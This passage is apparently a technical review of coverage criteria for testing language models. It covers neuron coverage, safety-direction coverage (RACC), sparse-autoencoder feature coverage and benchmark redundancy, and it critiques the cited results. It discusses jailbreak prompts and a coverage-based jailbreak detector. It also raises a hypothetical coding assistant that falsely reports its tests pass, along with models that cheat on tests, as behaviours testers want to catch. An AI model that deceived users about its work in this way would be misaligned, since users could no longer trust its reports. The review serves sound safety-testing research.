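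The table shows how much coverage rose when each altered set was added to the original texts. Decoder-only models, such as LLaMA, write text from left to right, and encoder-only models, such as BERT, read a whole text at once.

| Criterion | Decoder-only, noise | Decoder-only, adversarial | Encoder-only, noise | Encoder-only, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.25 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
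| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 0.019 | 0.041 | 0.024 | 0.026 |
| k-multisection, k = 100 | 0.038 | 0.042 | 0.028 | 0.029 |
| Boundary coverage | 0.216 | 0.221 | 0.193 | 0.198 |
| Covariance measure | −0.019 | −0.013 | −0.007 | −0.013 |
| Causality-aware | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.007 | 0.010 |

Harmless noise raises boundary coverage about as much as adversarial texts do. In decoder-only models, coverage rises by 0.221 with adversarial texts and by 0.216 with noise. In encoder-decoder models, such as T5, noise raises it more than adversarial texts do (0.208 against 0.199).

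Over all 11 settings and three types of model, coverage rises by an average of 4.6 percentage points with noise and 4.8 with adversarial texts. The paper's abstract gives the difference between the two as 0.32% and a passage in the body gives 0.28%, but the difference averages 0.23 percentage points across the individual results. It is statistically significant in 16 of the 33 comparisons, so it is probably real for some criteria, but by any of these figures it is too small to be much use to a tester.

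Two results for decoder-only models are more encouraging. Adversarial texts raised neuron coverage at the highest threshold about twice as much as noise did, and causality-aware coverage about six times as much. But both differences are much smaller in the other types of model. Some of the difference may also have nothing to do with errors, because an attack program keeps editing a text until it succeeds and so may make more changes than the noise does.

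A test suite for BERT can cover nearly every neuron and still reveal no failures. Ren and colleagues started with 5,000 original texts that the model classified correctly. These texts give a neuron coverage of 1.000 at a threshold of 0.25 and 0.999 at 0.5. Coverage has real room to rise only at 0.75, where it is 0.830. The attacks produced 5,000 slightly altered texts that the model got wrong, and a tester who stopped at full coverage would have missed all of them.

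### Variety and balance

Coverage works better as a measure of how varied a test suite is. Ren and colleagues compared 5,000 different texts with two suites made by repeatedly altering a small sample of them, one of the same size and one larger. They expected coverage to be highest for the original texts and lowest for the smaller altered suite. Boundary coverage on BERT, for instance, followed this order, at 0.496 for the original texts, 0.422 for the larger altered suite and 0.323 for the smaller one.

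They report that this order held in 26 of 33 configurations on the classification tasks (11 settings on each of three models). It held in 25 according to the printed values, because one result they count as a success has coverage of 0.479 for the original texts and 0.481 for the larger altered suite. It held in 18 of 22 configurations on translation and summarisation.

Most of the exceptions come from the two covariance measures and from neuron coverage at low thresholds, where it is already close to 1. The score of the variant that skips tests also depends on the order of the tests. Kim and colleagues give the example of a neuron whose outputs on four tests are 10, −10, 5 and −5. The variance after the first two tests is 100. Adding the other two would lower it to 62.5, so the measure skips them and the score stays at 100. If the tests with outputs of 5 and −5 come first, the variance starts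 at 25 and rises to a final score of 62.5.

Kim and colleagues also object to the expected order, which Ren and colleagues took from an earlier study that mainly tested image models. Inputs that look like near-copies to a person may be quite different inside the network. The noise experiment gives this some support, since harmless changes raised boundary coverage by about 0.2. The safer conclusion is only that coverage usually reflects how many distinct texts a suite was built from.

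The results on category balance are less open to this objection. Ren and colleagues compared suites of 2,500 texts from one category, 5,000 from the same category, and 5,000 split evenly between two categories. Coverage rose in that order in 30 of 33 configurations. On BERT, with a threshold of 0.75, neuron coverage rose from 0.590 to 0.675 when the suite doubled, and to 0.830 when half of the larger suite came from a second category.

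Ren and colleagues suggest using coverage to choose a balanced sample of texts for people to label, which could be useful when nobody has labelled them yet. Coverage is less helpful for finding rival behaviours, because a test suite can be balanced across topics without creating the conditions under which a model would cheat.

### Using coverage to guide the search

Ren and colleagues also used coverage to guide the search for new failures, as in the LeCov experiments. They started with 1,000 texts, altered them by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses or repeating words, and then made further changes to the altered texts that raised coverage. The table shows how many of 10,000 generated texts caused a classification error.

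| What guided the search | Texts that caused an error |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random changes) | 1,589 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| Strong activation coverage | 1,801 |
| All three | 2,045 |

Neuron coverage alone finds 15 more errors than random changes, a difference well within what chance would produce. The three criteria together find 456 more, which is a 29% increase, or 4.56 percentage points. The abstract reports 4.56%, but the introduction gives 3.35%, which none of the results support. On the writing tasks, the combined criteria also reduced output quality the most, lowering a standard score for overlap with reference texts by 10.65%, compared with 7.11% for random changes.

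This is the study's best evidence that coverage helps to find failures, but it may be flawed. The random method seems to alter only the original texts, whereas the guided search can alter the same text repeatedly. Heavily altered texts are more likely to cause errors, whatever their coverage. The combined search keeps a text if any of the three criteria rises, so it probably keeps the largest number of altered texts. Neuron coverage is often already near its maximum, so a search guided by it often keeps few. These differences alone might produce the pattern in the table. A fairer comparison would keep altered texts at random, as one of the comparison methods in the LeCov experiments did.

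### Coverage on jailbreak prompts

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model produce content it would normally refuse to produce. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, measured coverage on such prompts in four models. They started with 1,500 ordinary requests and added 500 prompts of one kind: paraphrases of those requests, plainly harmful requests, or jailbreaks made by wrapping harmful requests in attack templates. They recorded activity at the last token of each prompt, before the model answered. The table shows the relative increase in neuron coverage in the attention layers.

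| Model | Paraphrases | Plainly harmful requests | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 1.9% | 3.6% | 7.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 3.2% | 10.4% | 18.9% |
| Pythia-12B | 4.8% | 7.5% | 24.1% |
| Gemma-2-27B-it | 2.7% | 3.4% | 10.1% |

Jailbreaks raised coverage the most in every model. Coverage also rose in all four models when jailbreaks replaced 500 of the ordinary requests, so the larger suite doesn't fully explain the increase. The differences between kinds of request were much smaller in the feed-forward layers, where jailbreaks and plainly harmful requests both raised Llama-2's neuron coverage by 2.8%.

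Jailbreaks raise coverage even in OPT-125M and Pythia-12B, which had no safety training, and Pythia-12B shows the largest increase of all. The extra neurons therefore probably don't belong to a mechanism that gets around safety training. Zhou and colleagues suggest that jailbreaks may activate neurons linked to harmful subjects, or that their unusual templates and instructions may be responsible. The templates seem the better explanation, because plainly harmful requests concern similar subjects but raise coverage much less. The difference between jailbreaks and paraphrases also shrank in the three larger models as they wrote the first few tokens of their answers. It would probably have grown if coverage were measuring the production of harmful text.

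Zhou and colleagues didn't include harmless requests in equally elaborate templates, which would have served the same purpose as Ren and colleagues' noise set. Without that comparison, it is hard to say how much of the increase is related to harm.

The difference is large enough to build a detector on, whatever its cause. Zhou and colleagues counted the active neurons in each attention layer and trained a small network to classify prompts from these counts. OPT-125M has 12 attention layers, so its detector uses just 12 numbers per prompt. Average accuracy was 95.2% for OPT-125M, 93.9% for Llama-2 and 91.7% for Pythia-12B, and 93.61% overall. The detector also worked on three kinds of jailbreak not in its training data, though on one of them its accuracy for Pythia-12B was only 77%.

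These averages give equal weight to six sets of prompts, four of which contain only attacks. Real users mostly send harmless prompts, so false alarms matter more than the averages suggest. The detector wrongly flagged about 9% of TruthfulQA's harmless questions for Llama-2 and 18% for Pythia-12B. It had not trained on TruthfulQA, and it may have learned partly to recognise the dataset that supplied its ordinary requests.

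Zhou and colleagues also ranked tests by how much each adds to coverage. A simple cut-off separated 500 jailbreaks from 500 paraphrases with an average accuracy of 84% to 91%, depending on the model. This could save testers from running the same question twice in different words. But paraphrases are the easiest tests to recognise as redundant, and a harmless question on a new subject might pass the cut-off as easily as a jailbreak.

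### Detecting unusual inputs and judging a test suite

A detector classifies an input that someone has already found, whereas an adequacy criterion assesses a whole test suite, including whether it omits anything important. A model's internal activity can be very good for detection and still be useless for assessing adequacy, as a hypothetical network of five neurons shows.

| Input | Active neurons | Result |
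|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question A | 1, 2, 3 | correct |
| Ordinary question B | 3, 4 | correct |
| Misspelt question | 2, 5 | correct |
| Question with a trigger phrase | 1, 4 | failure |

The two ordinary questions activate four of the five neurons, so coverage is 80%. Adding the misspelt question raises coverage to 100% but reveals no failure. Adding the trigger phrase instead reveals the failure but leaves coverage at 80%, because the ordinary questions have already activated neurons 1 and 4 separately. A detector that checks whether neurons 1 and 4 are active together would classify all four inputs correctly, but a tester relying on neuron coverage would have no reason to write the test with the trigger phrase.

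A criterion that counted pairs of neurons would register the trigger phrase as new, but it would also register the misspelt question as new. A real model would produce a huge number of harmless new pairs to check.

Zhou and colleagues require a good coverage criterion to be sensitive to attacks. If Kim and colleagues are right that coverage and the power to reveal faults differ, this requirement is a mistake. A criterion could meet it just by responding to strange formatting, and a suite could then score well by including many jailbreaks built from the same few templates. To show that a criterion measures adequacy, researchers would need to compare suites of the same size and find that those with higher coverage miss fewer failures.

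The detector also depended on 2,500 labelled examples of the attacks it was meant to catch. Someone testing for a rival behaviour often has no examples, and wants to measure coverage because nobody knows which inputs would trigger it.

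## Can coverage be restricted to directions linked to safety?

Neuron-level criteria respond to almost anything new, including misspellings and odd formatting. *RACC* (Representation-Aware Coverage Criteria) tries to fix this by counting only activity along safety directions, which are directions in hidden-state space that researchers extract from harmful prompts. Ideally, coverage would rise when a test suite gains a new kind of attack and stay about the same when it gains a paraphrase or a harmless question.

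### From 100 harmful prompts to 64 directions

The tester starts with a calibration set, which by default contains 100 harmful prompts. The tester runs the model on them and records hidden states from layers 15 to 18 of 32, because earlier studies found that middle layers carry rich information about meaning. PCA then finds the 64 directions along which these hidden states vary most. Any new prompt x gets a score on each direction:

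score_j(x) = v_j · (h(x) − μ)

Here h(x) is the hidden state for the prompt, μ is the average hidden state over the calibration set, and v_j is the j-th direction. A score of zero means the prompt matches the average harmful prompt along that direction.

RACC has six criteria, three of which show the main ideas. With n directions, M clusters and a test suite T, they are:

direction coverage = |{j : score_j(x) > ε for some x in T}| / n

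pairwise coverage = |{pairs i, j : score_i(x) > ε and score_j(x) > ε for some x in T}| / (n(n − 1)/2)

cluster coverage = |{clusters that contain at least one x in T}| / M

The researchers call the directions "features" and the first measure "feature coverage", but the directions don't come from a sparse autoencoder, so "direction coverage" is a clearer name. The default threshold ε is 5 for single directions and 2.5 for pairs. For cluster coverage, the tester assigns each prompt's list of scores to the nearest of 32 cluster centres.

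This example has four directions and three prompts.

| Prompt | Scores on directions 1 to 4 | Directions above 5 | Pairs above 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 1, 0, 3 | 1 | 1 and 4 |
| B | 2, 7, 0, 3 | 2 | 2 and 4 |
| C | 6, 6, 1, 2 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 |

Two of the four directions are covered, so direction coverage is 50%. Three of the six possible pairs are covered, so pairwise coverage is also 50%. Prompt C covers no new direction, but it covers a new pair, which neuron coverage could not detect. If there were four clusters, with centres at (6, 0, 0, 3), (2, 6, 0, 3), (6, 6, 0, 2) and (0, 0, 7, 0), the prompts would fall in the first three, and cluster coverage would be 75%.

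The other three criteria are variations on these. One counts the directions that score in the top two for at least one prompt. Another divides each direction's range into ten sections, as k-multisection coverage does for neurons. The last counts clusters that contain a prompt far from the centre.

### Adding harmless prompts, paraphrases and jailbreaks

The researchers tested RACC on 7-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna, Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5. They took harmful prompts from the benchmarks SorryBench (over 400 prompts in 44 categories) and ORBench-Toxic (thousands of prompts in 10 categories). They then added one of four sets to a plain suite of harmful prompts: more harmful prompts chosen at random, paraphrases of prompts already in the suite, harmless prompts from the Alpaca dataset, or successful jailbreaks, which here means benchmark prompts that the model answered instead of refusing.

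For comparison, they used the five neuron-level criteria that Zhou and colleagues had applied to language models. The table shows the relative increase in coverage, averaged over the three models and over all the criteria of each type.

| Prompts added | SorryBench, RACC | SorryBench, neuron-level | ORBench, RACC | ORBench, neuron-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harmful prompts | 5.82% | 8.75% | 11.02% | 7.90% |
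| Paraphrases | 1.74% | 7.77% | 6.74% | 21.65% |
| Harmless prompts | 0.76% | 21.56% | 2.68% | 43.26% |
| Successful jailbreaks | 7.67% | 9.60% | 17.89% | 12.89% |

RACC clearly handles harmless prompts better than neuron-level coverage does. Adding them barely raises RACC's coverage but raises neuron-level coverage more than any other addition does. When harmless prompts replaced some of the harmful ones on SorryBench, RACC's average coverage fell by 4.90% and the neuron-level average rose by 16.76%.

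The neuron-level average exaggerates the contrast because it mixes very different quantities. Adding harmless prompts on SorryBench raised plain neuron coverage by only 0.56%, because it was already at 99%. Another criterion counts distinct patterns of highly active neurons. For Qwen on SorryBench, this count started at 200 and rose by exactly 25% whichever set was added, presumably because each prompt has its own pattern, which makes the criterion little more than a count of prompts.

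RACC also helped to filter tests. The researchers built a pool of 50% new harmful prompts, 40% paraphrases and 10% harmless prompts, and kept only those that raised coverage by a set amount. On SorryBench, 70% of the prompts RACC kept were new harmful ones, compared with 39% for the neuron-level criteria, which did worse than random selection. In a separate pool of successful and failed jailbreaks, 83% of RACC's selections were successful, compared with 53%.

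### The weaker evidence on jailbreaks

Successful jailbreaks should raise coverage more than the same number of ordinary harmful prompts. On ORBench, they raise RACC's coverage about 1.6 times as much (17.89% against 11.02%). But the ratio is about the same for the neuron-level average (12.89% against 7.90%), so RACC has no advantage by this measure.

On SorryBench, the difference between jailbreaks and ordinary harmful prompts is small, and some criteria don't show it. Direction coverage rises by 5.01% with jailbreaks and 5.18% with ordinary harmful prompts. *RACC* uses the default Vicuna setup on this benchmark in four of its experiments, so readers can check how stable the result is.

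| Experiment | More harmful prompts | Successful jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | 7.62% | 7.63% |
| Varying the calibration set | 5.76% | 10.20% |
| Varying the number of directions | 7.65% | 7.94% |
| Varying the thresholds (average of the six criteria) | 7.51% | 4.53% |

Jailbreaks add much more coverage than ordinary harmful prompts in one experiment, about the same in two and less in the other. Vicuna's 13-billion-parameter version gives a clearer result in RACC's favour (7.88% against 1.40%), but the threshold experiments on the smaller version count against it. Those experiments used three settings of each criterion on each benchmark, and jailbreaks added less coverage than ordinary harmful prompts in 29 of the 36 cases. The accompanying text nevertheless describes the gain from jailbreaks as consistently and substantially larger.

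Even a reliable difference would partly result from how the researchers chose the calibration set. They drew it from the same benchmark as the tests and gave priority to successful jailbreaks. The directions therefore reflect how successful jailbreaks in that benchmark vary, and other jailbreaks from it are likely to score highly on them. The filtering results are less impressive for the same reason.

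Coverage also depends heavily on the fixed threshold chosen. On SorryBench, Vicuna's plain suite covers 72% of directions at a threshold of 3, 52% at 5 and 20% at 8. Qwen's plain suite already covers 99% of directions and practically all 2,016 pairs at the default thresholds, so these two criteria can't distinguish a good suite from a better one. An adaptive version, AdaRACC, sets the threshold at the 90th percentile of the calibration scores, which should make figures for different models easier to compare.

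### Directions without labels

PCA uses no information about which prompts are harmful or why. Because every prompt in the calibration set is harmful, it finds how harmful prompts differ from one another. These differences may include the type of harm, but also length, grammar or tone. The procedure doesn't compare harmful requests with harmless ones.

The researchers labelled some of the directions afterwards by reading the prompts that scored highest. They labelled one "Violence / Weapons" because its top prompts included "How to make a crossbow at home?" and "How to make a spear at home?" Both prompts are about weapons, but their wording is also nearly identical. The two examples for "Sexual content" both begin "Explain the concept of", and those for "Unethical / Deception" both ask the model to write a tutorial or guide. So the directions could represent subjects, sentence patterns or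 a mixture.

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence that classifiers trained to detect harmful prompts may rely on sentence patterns. The researchers trained simple classifiers on a model's hidden states, and these were almost perfectly accurate on prompts from the same datasets. The researchers then replaced the harmful content with something innocent but kept the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". For Llama 3.1 8B, a classifier trained on prompts from the HarmBench benchmark was 99.3% accurate on the original test prompts but 21.0% accurate on the innocent versions, most of which it still flagged as harmful. Accuracy recovered to 98.0% when the researchers reworded these innocent prompts.

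RACC doesn't train a classifier, so this result doesn't directly apply to it. But the result still casts doubt on Alpaca prompts as a control, since they differ from the benchmark prompts in style as well as in harmfulness. RACC might ignore them because of their phrasing. A better control would be harmless requests worded like the harmful ones, such as the prompt about bread.

Some harmless questions score highly. The prompt that adds the most to pairwise coverage for Vicuna on ORBench is "Can you explain your approach to protecting user data from hackers?" It exceeds the threshold on 24 directions at once and so covers 276 pairs, or 14% of the total. *RACC* interprets this as exposing interactions between privacy, hacking and deception. A simpler explanation is that the question is unusual for this benchmark.

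### The sign of a direction

PCA finds lines of greatest variation but does not determine which way along each line is positive, so the software can return v or −v, and both are equally correct. Bro, Acar and Kolda (2008) warn in *Resolving the Sign Ambiguity in the Singular Value Decomposition* that this choice can significantly affect the conclusions people draw. The sign matters for RACC because the printed formulas count only scores above a positive threshold. If direction 1 in the example pointed the other way, its scores of 6, 2 and 6 would become −6, −2 and −6. Direction coverage would fall from two of four to one of four, and pairwise coverage from three of six to one of six, although the model and the prompts were the same.

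The researchers may have avoided this in practice. *RACC*'s text describes the score as the "magnitude" of a projection, and AdaRACC derives its thresholds from absolute values. In one case study, a prompt falls in the lowest of the ten sections on all 64 directions, which the researchers interpret as low intensity. That makes sense if the sections start at zero, but with signed scores the lowest section would hold the most negative values.

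Taking absolute values solves the sign problem but creates a smaller one, because opposite scores then count as the same. Suppose requests about weapons score +6 on a direction and requests for libel score −6. Either kind alone would cover the direction, so the suite could lack the other without lowering the coverage figure.

### Changing the calibration set

The researchers checked how many calibration prompts RACC needs, again using Vicuna and SorryBench.

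| Calibration prompts | More harmful prompts | Harmless prompts | Successful jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.71% | 0.06% | 0.73% |
| 20 | 3.70% | 2.23% | 4.56% |
| 50 | 6.04% | 1.13% | 8.31% |
| 100 | 5.76% | 0.22% | 10.20% |

They concede that ten prompts are too few but consider the results reasonable with 20 or more. The order is as expected from that point, but with 20 prompts, replacing ordinary harmful prompts with jailbreaks lowers coverage by 1.47%, when it should raise it.

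The subjects of the calibration prompts probably matter more than their number. A property that is the same in all the prompts has no variance, so PCA finds no direction for it. After the average is subtracted, 100 prompts can vary in at most 99 dimensions, while a hidden state in Vicuna has 4,096. If no prompt is about tampering with log files, for example, the model may represent that subject mostly outside the 64 directions, and a test suite could reach full coverage without testing it.

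The researchers want coverage to depend on the calibration set because this lets testers choose the kinds of harm they care about. They also report that coverage varies with how well a test suite matches the chosen concepts. This works for a list of known harms, much as programmers use a specification to choose test cases, but a high score can't show that the list is complete.

### A deceptive answer to a harmless request

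The safety directions are based on what users ask for, but many rival behaviours concern what the model does. Suppose a user asks a coding assistant whether its changes pass all the tests, and the assistant says they do, although it has recorded two failures. The request is harmless, so it would probably score low on directions based on requests for weapons or fake news. It would probably also score low on the direction labelled "Unethical / Deception", because that direction's top prompts come from users who want help deceiving other people.

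*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found that models encode whether an instruction is harmful mainly at the instruction's tokens, and whether to refuse mainly at the tokens that follow. Adding the harmfulness direction to the hidden states for a harmless instruction could make a model treat the instruction as harmful, while adding the refusal direction tended to produce a refusal directly. A test suite could therefore cover many kinds of harmful request without covering the different ways a model might decide to respond. Deception might also begin only partway through an answer, after the point where RACC scores the prompt.

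RACC could still register the deceptive assistant if its deception shifted the hidden state along one of the 64 directions. Suppose the shift is 10 units long. It raises a direction's score by 10 times the cosine of the angle between them, so a score that starts at zero passes the threshold of 5 only if the cosine is above 0.5. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, which would raise the score by only 0.16. Real directions aren't random, though, and the cosine could be higher if a model uses some of the same machinery to recognise deception in a request and to deceive someone itself. Researchers could test this by comparing the scores when a model answers the same harmless questions honestly and deceptively.

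A tester who already had examples of the model deceiving someone could use them as the calibration set instead of the harmful requests. Sparse autoencoders don't need such examples, because they learn their features from large amounts of general text.

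## What does coverage over learned features say about a test suite?

Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features come with text labels, so a list of the features that a test suite fails to activate should show which subjects the suite leaves out. Researchers have made such lists for training data and for benchmarks, the standard test suites used to compare models.

### Features missing from ten benchmarks

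*Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) looks for gaps in ten widely used benchmarks. Two test factual accuracy, two mathematics, four reasoning and two social bias. The researchers ran the questions through Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and passed its hidden states at layer 19 through a ready-made dictionary of features, which they call concepts.

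For each question, they add up a feature's activation over all the tokens and divide by the number of tokens. They then add up these values over the whole benchmark and compare the total with that of the average feature:

coverage(b, c) = (total for feature c in benchmark b) / (average total over all features)

Suppose a dictionary has four features, with totals of 12, 6, 2 and 0 on some benchmark. Dividing each total by the average, 5, gives coverage of 2.4, 1.2, 0.4 and 0. Coverage for a whole suite is the mean over its benchmarks, so small and large benchmarks count equally. A feature is "missing" if its coverage is below e⁻⁵, or about 0.007.

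A missing feature may therefore have been active occasionally, because dividing by the number of tokens shrinks short bursts, just as averaging a neuron's output over a prompt does. This mistake is fairly harmless, since the tester only writes an unnecessary test. The opposite mistake is also possible. With ten benchmarks, a feature is left off the list if one benchmark gives it a coverage of 0.07 and the other nine never activate it.

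The suite as a whole missed 314 features, about 1% of the dictionary, but every individual benchmark except Vectara, a test of factual accuracy, missed at least 30%. These gaps aren't necessarily faults, since a mathematics benchmark doesn't need to cover cooking, but some look relevant. For example, AGIEval, a set of exam questions, missed a feature labelled "The need for thorough and objective assessment of evidence".

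Many of the features with little or no coverage concern the assistant itself. Features missing from the whole suite include "The assistant needs to explain its limitations or capabilities" and "The assistant explaining why it needs more information". "The assistant should maintain professional boundaries when asked to roleplay" is among the ten least covered. These gaps are relevant to concerns about rival behaviours, because a model that misleads its users might well do so when describing its own limits or instructions.

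But the researchers measured activations only on the questions, not on the model's answers. A feature for explaining why the assistant needs more information would naturally be active while the assistant is giving that explanation. Some of the 314 features may be missing only because nobody recorded activations on the answers.

Bohacek and colleagues did include the answers when they analysed Chatbot Arena, a collection of real conversations in which people vote for the better of two replies. The least covered features there included "The assistant should reject inappropriate or NSFW requests" and "Discussions of factual accuracy and consistency checking". Leaving out the answers therefore probably doesn't explain all the gaps in coverage of refusals and accuracy.

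The feature labels also need checking. The paper concludes that benchmarks overrepresent obedience, authority and instruction-following, but its examples of the best-covered features are about Premier League football and the start of a new conversation. Football is surprising, because the suite is made up largely of mathematics, reasoning and bias questions. When the researchers repeated the analysis with Gemma 2 2B, a smaller model with its own dictionary, the missing features included "questions and references to uncertainty or confusion", although most of the suite consists of questions. These labels are either wrong or too broad to show what the features respond to. A tester should read the passages that activate a feature before writing tests for it, and the researchers released a web tool that makes this easier.

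### How reliable is the list of gaps?

Bohacek and colleagues reran the analysis 100 times, each time dropping a random 20% of the questions in every benchmark. Llama's coverage scores had a standard deviation of 0.025, which is small next to the average score (always 1) but nearly four times the cut-off for a missing feature. The scores are therefore stable overall, but the standard deviation doesn't show whether the same 314 features would be missing each time.

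The comparison with Gemma's dictionary is also encouraging but loose. The coverage scores had similar distributions, and some poorly covered features seemed to match. For example, Llama's "Discussions of factual accuracy and consistency checking" resembles Gemma's "Terms related to correctness and accuracy in responses or answers". The matches are selected examples, and the paper doesn't count how many features have a counterpart.

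The method also scores how well the model performs on each feature. This score is an average of the model's results, weighted by how active the feature was on each question:

performance(b, c) = Σ (result on question i × activation of c on i) / Σ (activation of c on i)

If a feature has an activation of 3 on a question the model gets right and 1 on a question it gets wrong, its performance score is 0.75. Llama scored lowest on features about setting boundaries and politely rejecting requests, and on some about dates and arithmetic. A low score means that the model gave wrong answers to questions on which the feature was active, not that the model is bad at what the label describes. A feature active on only one question can score only 0 or 1.

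As a check, the researchers removed less than 1% of the questions, those closely tied to the best-performing features, and median performance fell by 0.6%. Removing questions tied to the worst-performing features raised it by 1.3%. These results suggest that the code works, but the formula makes them almost inevitable, since the model tended to get the first set of questions right and the second set wrong.

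A more independent check compares the results with AutoDetect, a tool in which language models write and grade questions to find another model's weaknesses. AutoDetect found weaknesses in 43 of its 116 categories for each model. The feature method flagged 42 of those 43 for Llama and all 43 for Gemma, but it also flagged all the other 73 categories for both models. A method that flags nearly every category will catch nearly every weakness, so this comparison provides almost no evidence about whether the method can tell weak areas from strong ones.

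Bohacek and colleagues also acknowledge that their method can find gaps only among the features in the dictionary, so it misses any mechanism the dictionary lacks.

### Using features to measure redundancy

*Qwen-Scope* uses feature coverage to identify tests a developer could drop. Running every model on every benchmark is expensive, and many questions differ only in their details. One of its example questions asks what percentage of some spools of thread are blue, and another asks what percentage of some socks are red.

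A question's active features are those above zero at its last token. The "feature footprint" of a benchmark, written F(D), is the set of all features active on at least one of its N questions. The coverage curve shows how quickly a growing sample of questions fills this footprint. Its value cₙ is the average share of F(D) that n randomly chosen questions activate. The redundancy score is then

redundancy = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N) / |F(D)|

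The table compares two invented benchmarks of three questions each.

| Active features of the three questions | Size of footprint | c₁ | c₂ | c₃ | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4}, {1, 2, 3} | 4 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 1 | 2.67 / 4 = 0.67 |
| {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6}, {7, 8, 9} | 9 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 | 2 / 9 = 0.22 |

In the first benchmark, each question activates three of the four features. Two of the three pairs of questions activate all four features and the other pair activates three, so c₂ is 0.92. In the second benchmark, every question adds three new features, and the redundancy is a third as high.

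The Qwen researchers tested the score against a direct measure of redundancy that requires running the models. They ranked 26 checkpoints (versions of a model saved during pre-training, with different amounts and mixtures of data) by accuracy on a full benchmark. They then measured how well random subsets of the questions reproduced this ranking, and averaged the agreement over all subset sizes. If a few questions can reproduce the ranking, the benchmark is redundant. Across 17 benchmarks, the rank correlation between the score and this direct measure was about 0.85.

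### Does the size of the benchmark explain the correlation?

Both measures tend to rise with the number of questions, which could make them correlate even if the features carried little information. For the direct measure, suppose 200 questions are always enough to settle the ranking. The ranking is then unsettled over the first 20% of subset sizes in a benchmark of 1,000 questions, but over only the first 1% in a benchmark of 20,000, so the larger benchmark has higher average agreement.

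The feature score can be rewritten as

redundancy = (average of c₁ to c_N) × N / |F(D)|

The average always lies between 0.5 and 1, because each added question contributes, on average, no more new features than the one before. The ratio N / |F(D)| can vary much more. It usually grows with N, since large benchmarks keep activating features already in the footprint, and the footprint cannot contain more features than the dictionary.

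*Qwen-Scope* partly answers this objection. GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems, is more redundant on both measures than MMLU-Redux, a general knowledge test with 3,000 questions. SuperGPQA has 26,529 questions but relatively low redundancy. Size therefore isn't the whole explanation, but these are only three of the 17 benchmarks. *Qwen-Scope* doesn't check how well the number of questions alone predicts the direct measure, or sample the same number of questions from every benchmark, so we can't tell how much of the 0.85 comes from the features.

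### Overlap between benchmarks

Footprints can also show whether two benchmarks test similar things. The overlap of one benchmark with another is the share of its footprint that the other also activates:

overlap(A, B) = |F(A) ∩ F(B)| / |F(A)|

The overlap of GSM8K with MATH, a set of harder competition problems, is 0.63, while the overlap of MATH with GSM8K is 0.10. Both calculations use the same number of shared features, so MATH's footprint must be about six times as large as GSM8K's. This fits the intuition that competition problems require most of the skills needed for school problems, and many others.

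The Qwen researchers compared overlap with similarity in model scores for 28 pairs of benchmarks. They used a symmetrical measure of overlap, the number of shared features divided by the size of the smaller footprint. The correlation was 0.68. It rose to 0.76 when they adjusted for general ability, since models with more training tend to improve on all benchmarks. Unlike the redundancy result, this one controls for an obvious confounder.

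*Qwen-Scope* concludes that a suite containing MATH can drop GSM8K with little loss of information for comparing models. That may be right, but 37% of the features in GSM8K's footprint are absent from MATH's. Someone searching for rival behaviours would want to look at those features before dropping GSM8K.

The footprint also leaves out most of what happens while the model works on a question, because it includes only features active at the last token of the prompt. The encoder keeps at most 50 or 100 features per token, so even a very long question contributes no more than that. A feature that is active only when the model reads a test file's name halfway through the prompt, or when it later writes a false claim, doesn't enter the footprint. The last token is still a sensible choice for summarising a question, because the model has read everything by then and is about to answer.

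### How many prompts does it take to activate most features?

*Enabling Precise Topic Alignment in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Joshi, Cintas and Speakman, 2025) measures how feature coverage grows with the number of prompts, because its method of steering a model towards a topic depends on knowing what each feature responds to. Joshi et al. drew random samples from a pool of nearly a million prompts covering 660 tasks, and counted the features in GPT-2 and Gemma that were active at least once.

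In the first layer, most of the smaller dictionaries passed 99% coverage at about 2¹⁴ prompts. (The paper gives this as roughly 8,000, but 2¹⁴ is 16,384.) Dictionaries for other layers had lower coverage with the same number of prompts. Joshi and colleagues suggest that those dictionaries contain more features that are rarely or never active. This matters for rival behaviours because a mechanism for cheating on a test probably depends on features in later layers, where the model has combined information from many tokens.

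A later revision of the paper reports coverage for several dictionaries on a fixed set of reference prompts. It ranges from about 26% for one layer of Pythia-70M to 97% for Gemma 2 2B. For GPT-2, the prompts activate 72% of a dictionary of about 32,000 features and 39% of one of about 128,000. That 39% is about 50,000 features, more than twice as many as the prompts activate in the smaller dictionary. A coverage percentage therefore means little without the dictionary's size, just as a neuron coverage figure means little without its threshold.

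If a dictionary had 32,768 equally common features and 32 were active at each token, each feature would be active on one token in 1,024. About 50 prompts of 100 tokens would then activate 99% of the dictionary. Joshi and colleagues found much larger numbers, which shows how much features differ in frequency.

For a feature that is active on a share p of prompts, the chance that n random prompts activate it at least once is

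1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table shows what this means for rare features.

| Feature is active on | Chance with 1,000 prompts | Chance with 16,384 prompts | Prompts needed for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 prompts | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | about 460 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | about 4,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 81% | about 46,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 15% | about 460,000 |

Coverage therefore rises quickly at first and then very slowly. A suite could reach 95% coverage with ordinary questions and still miss nearly all the rare features, which may include those linked to a rival behaviour. Writing prompts from the features' labels should reach them much more efficiently than adding random prompts, and researchers have tried this for training data.

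### Choosing training data by feature coverage

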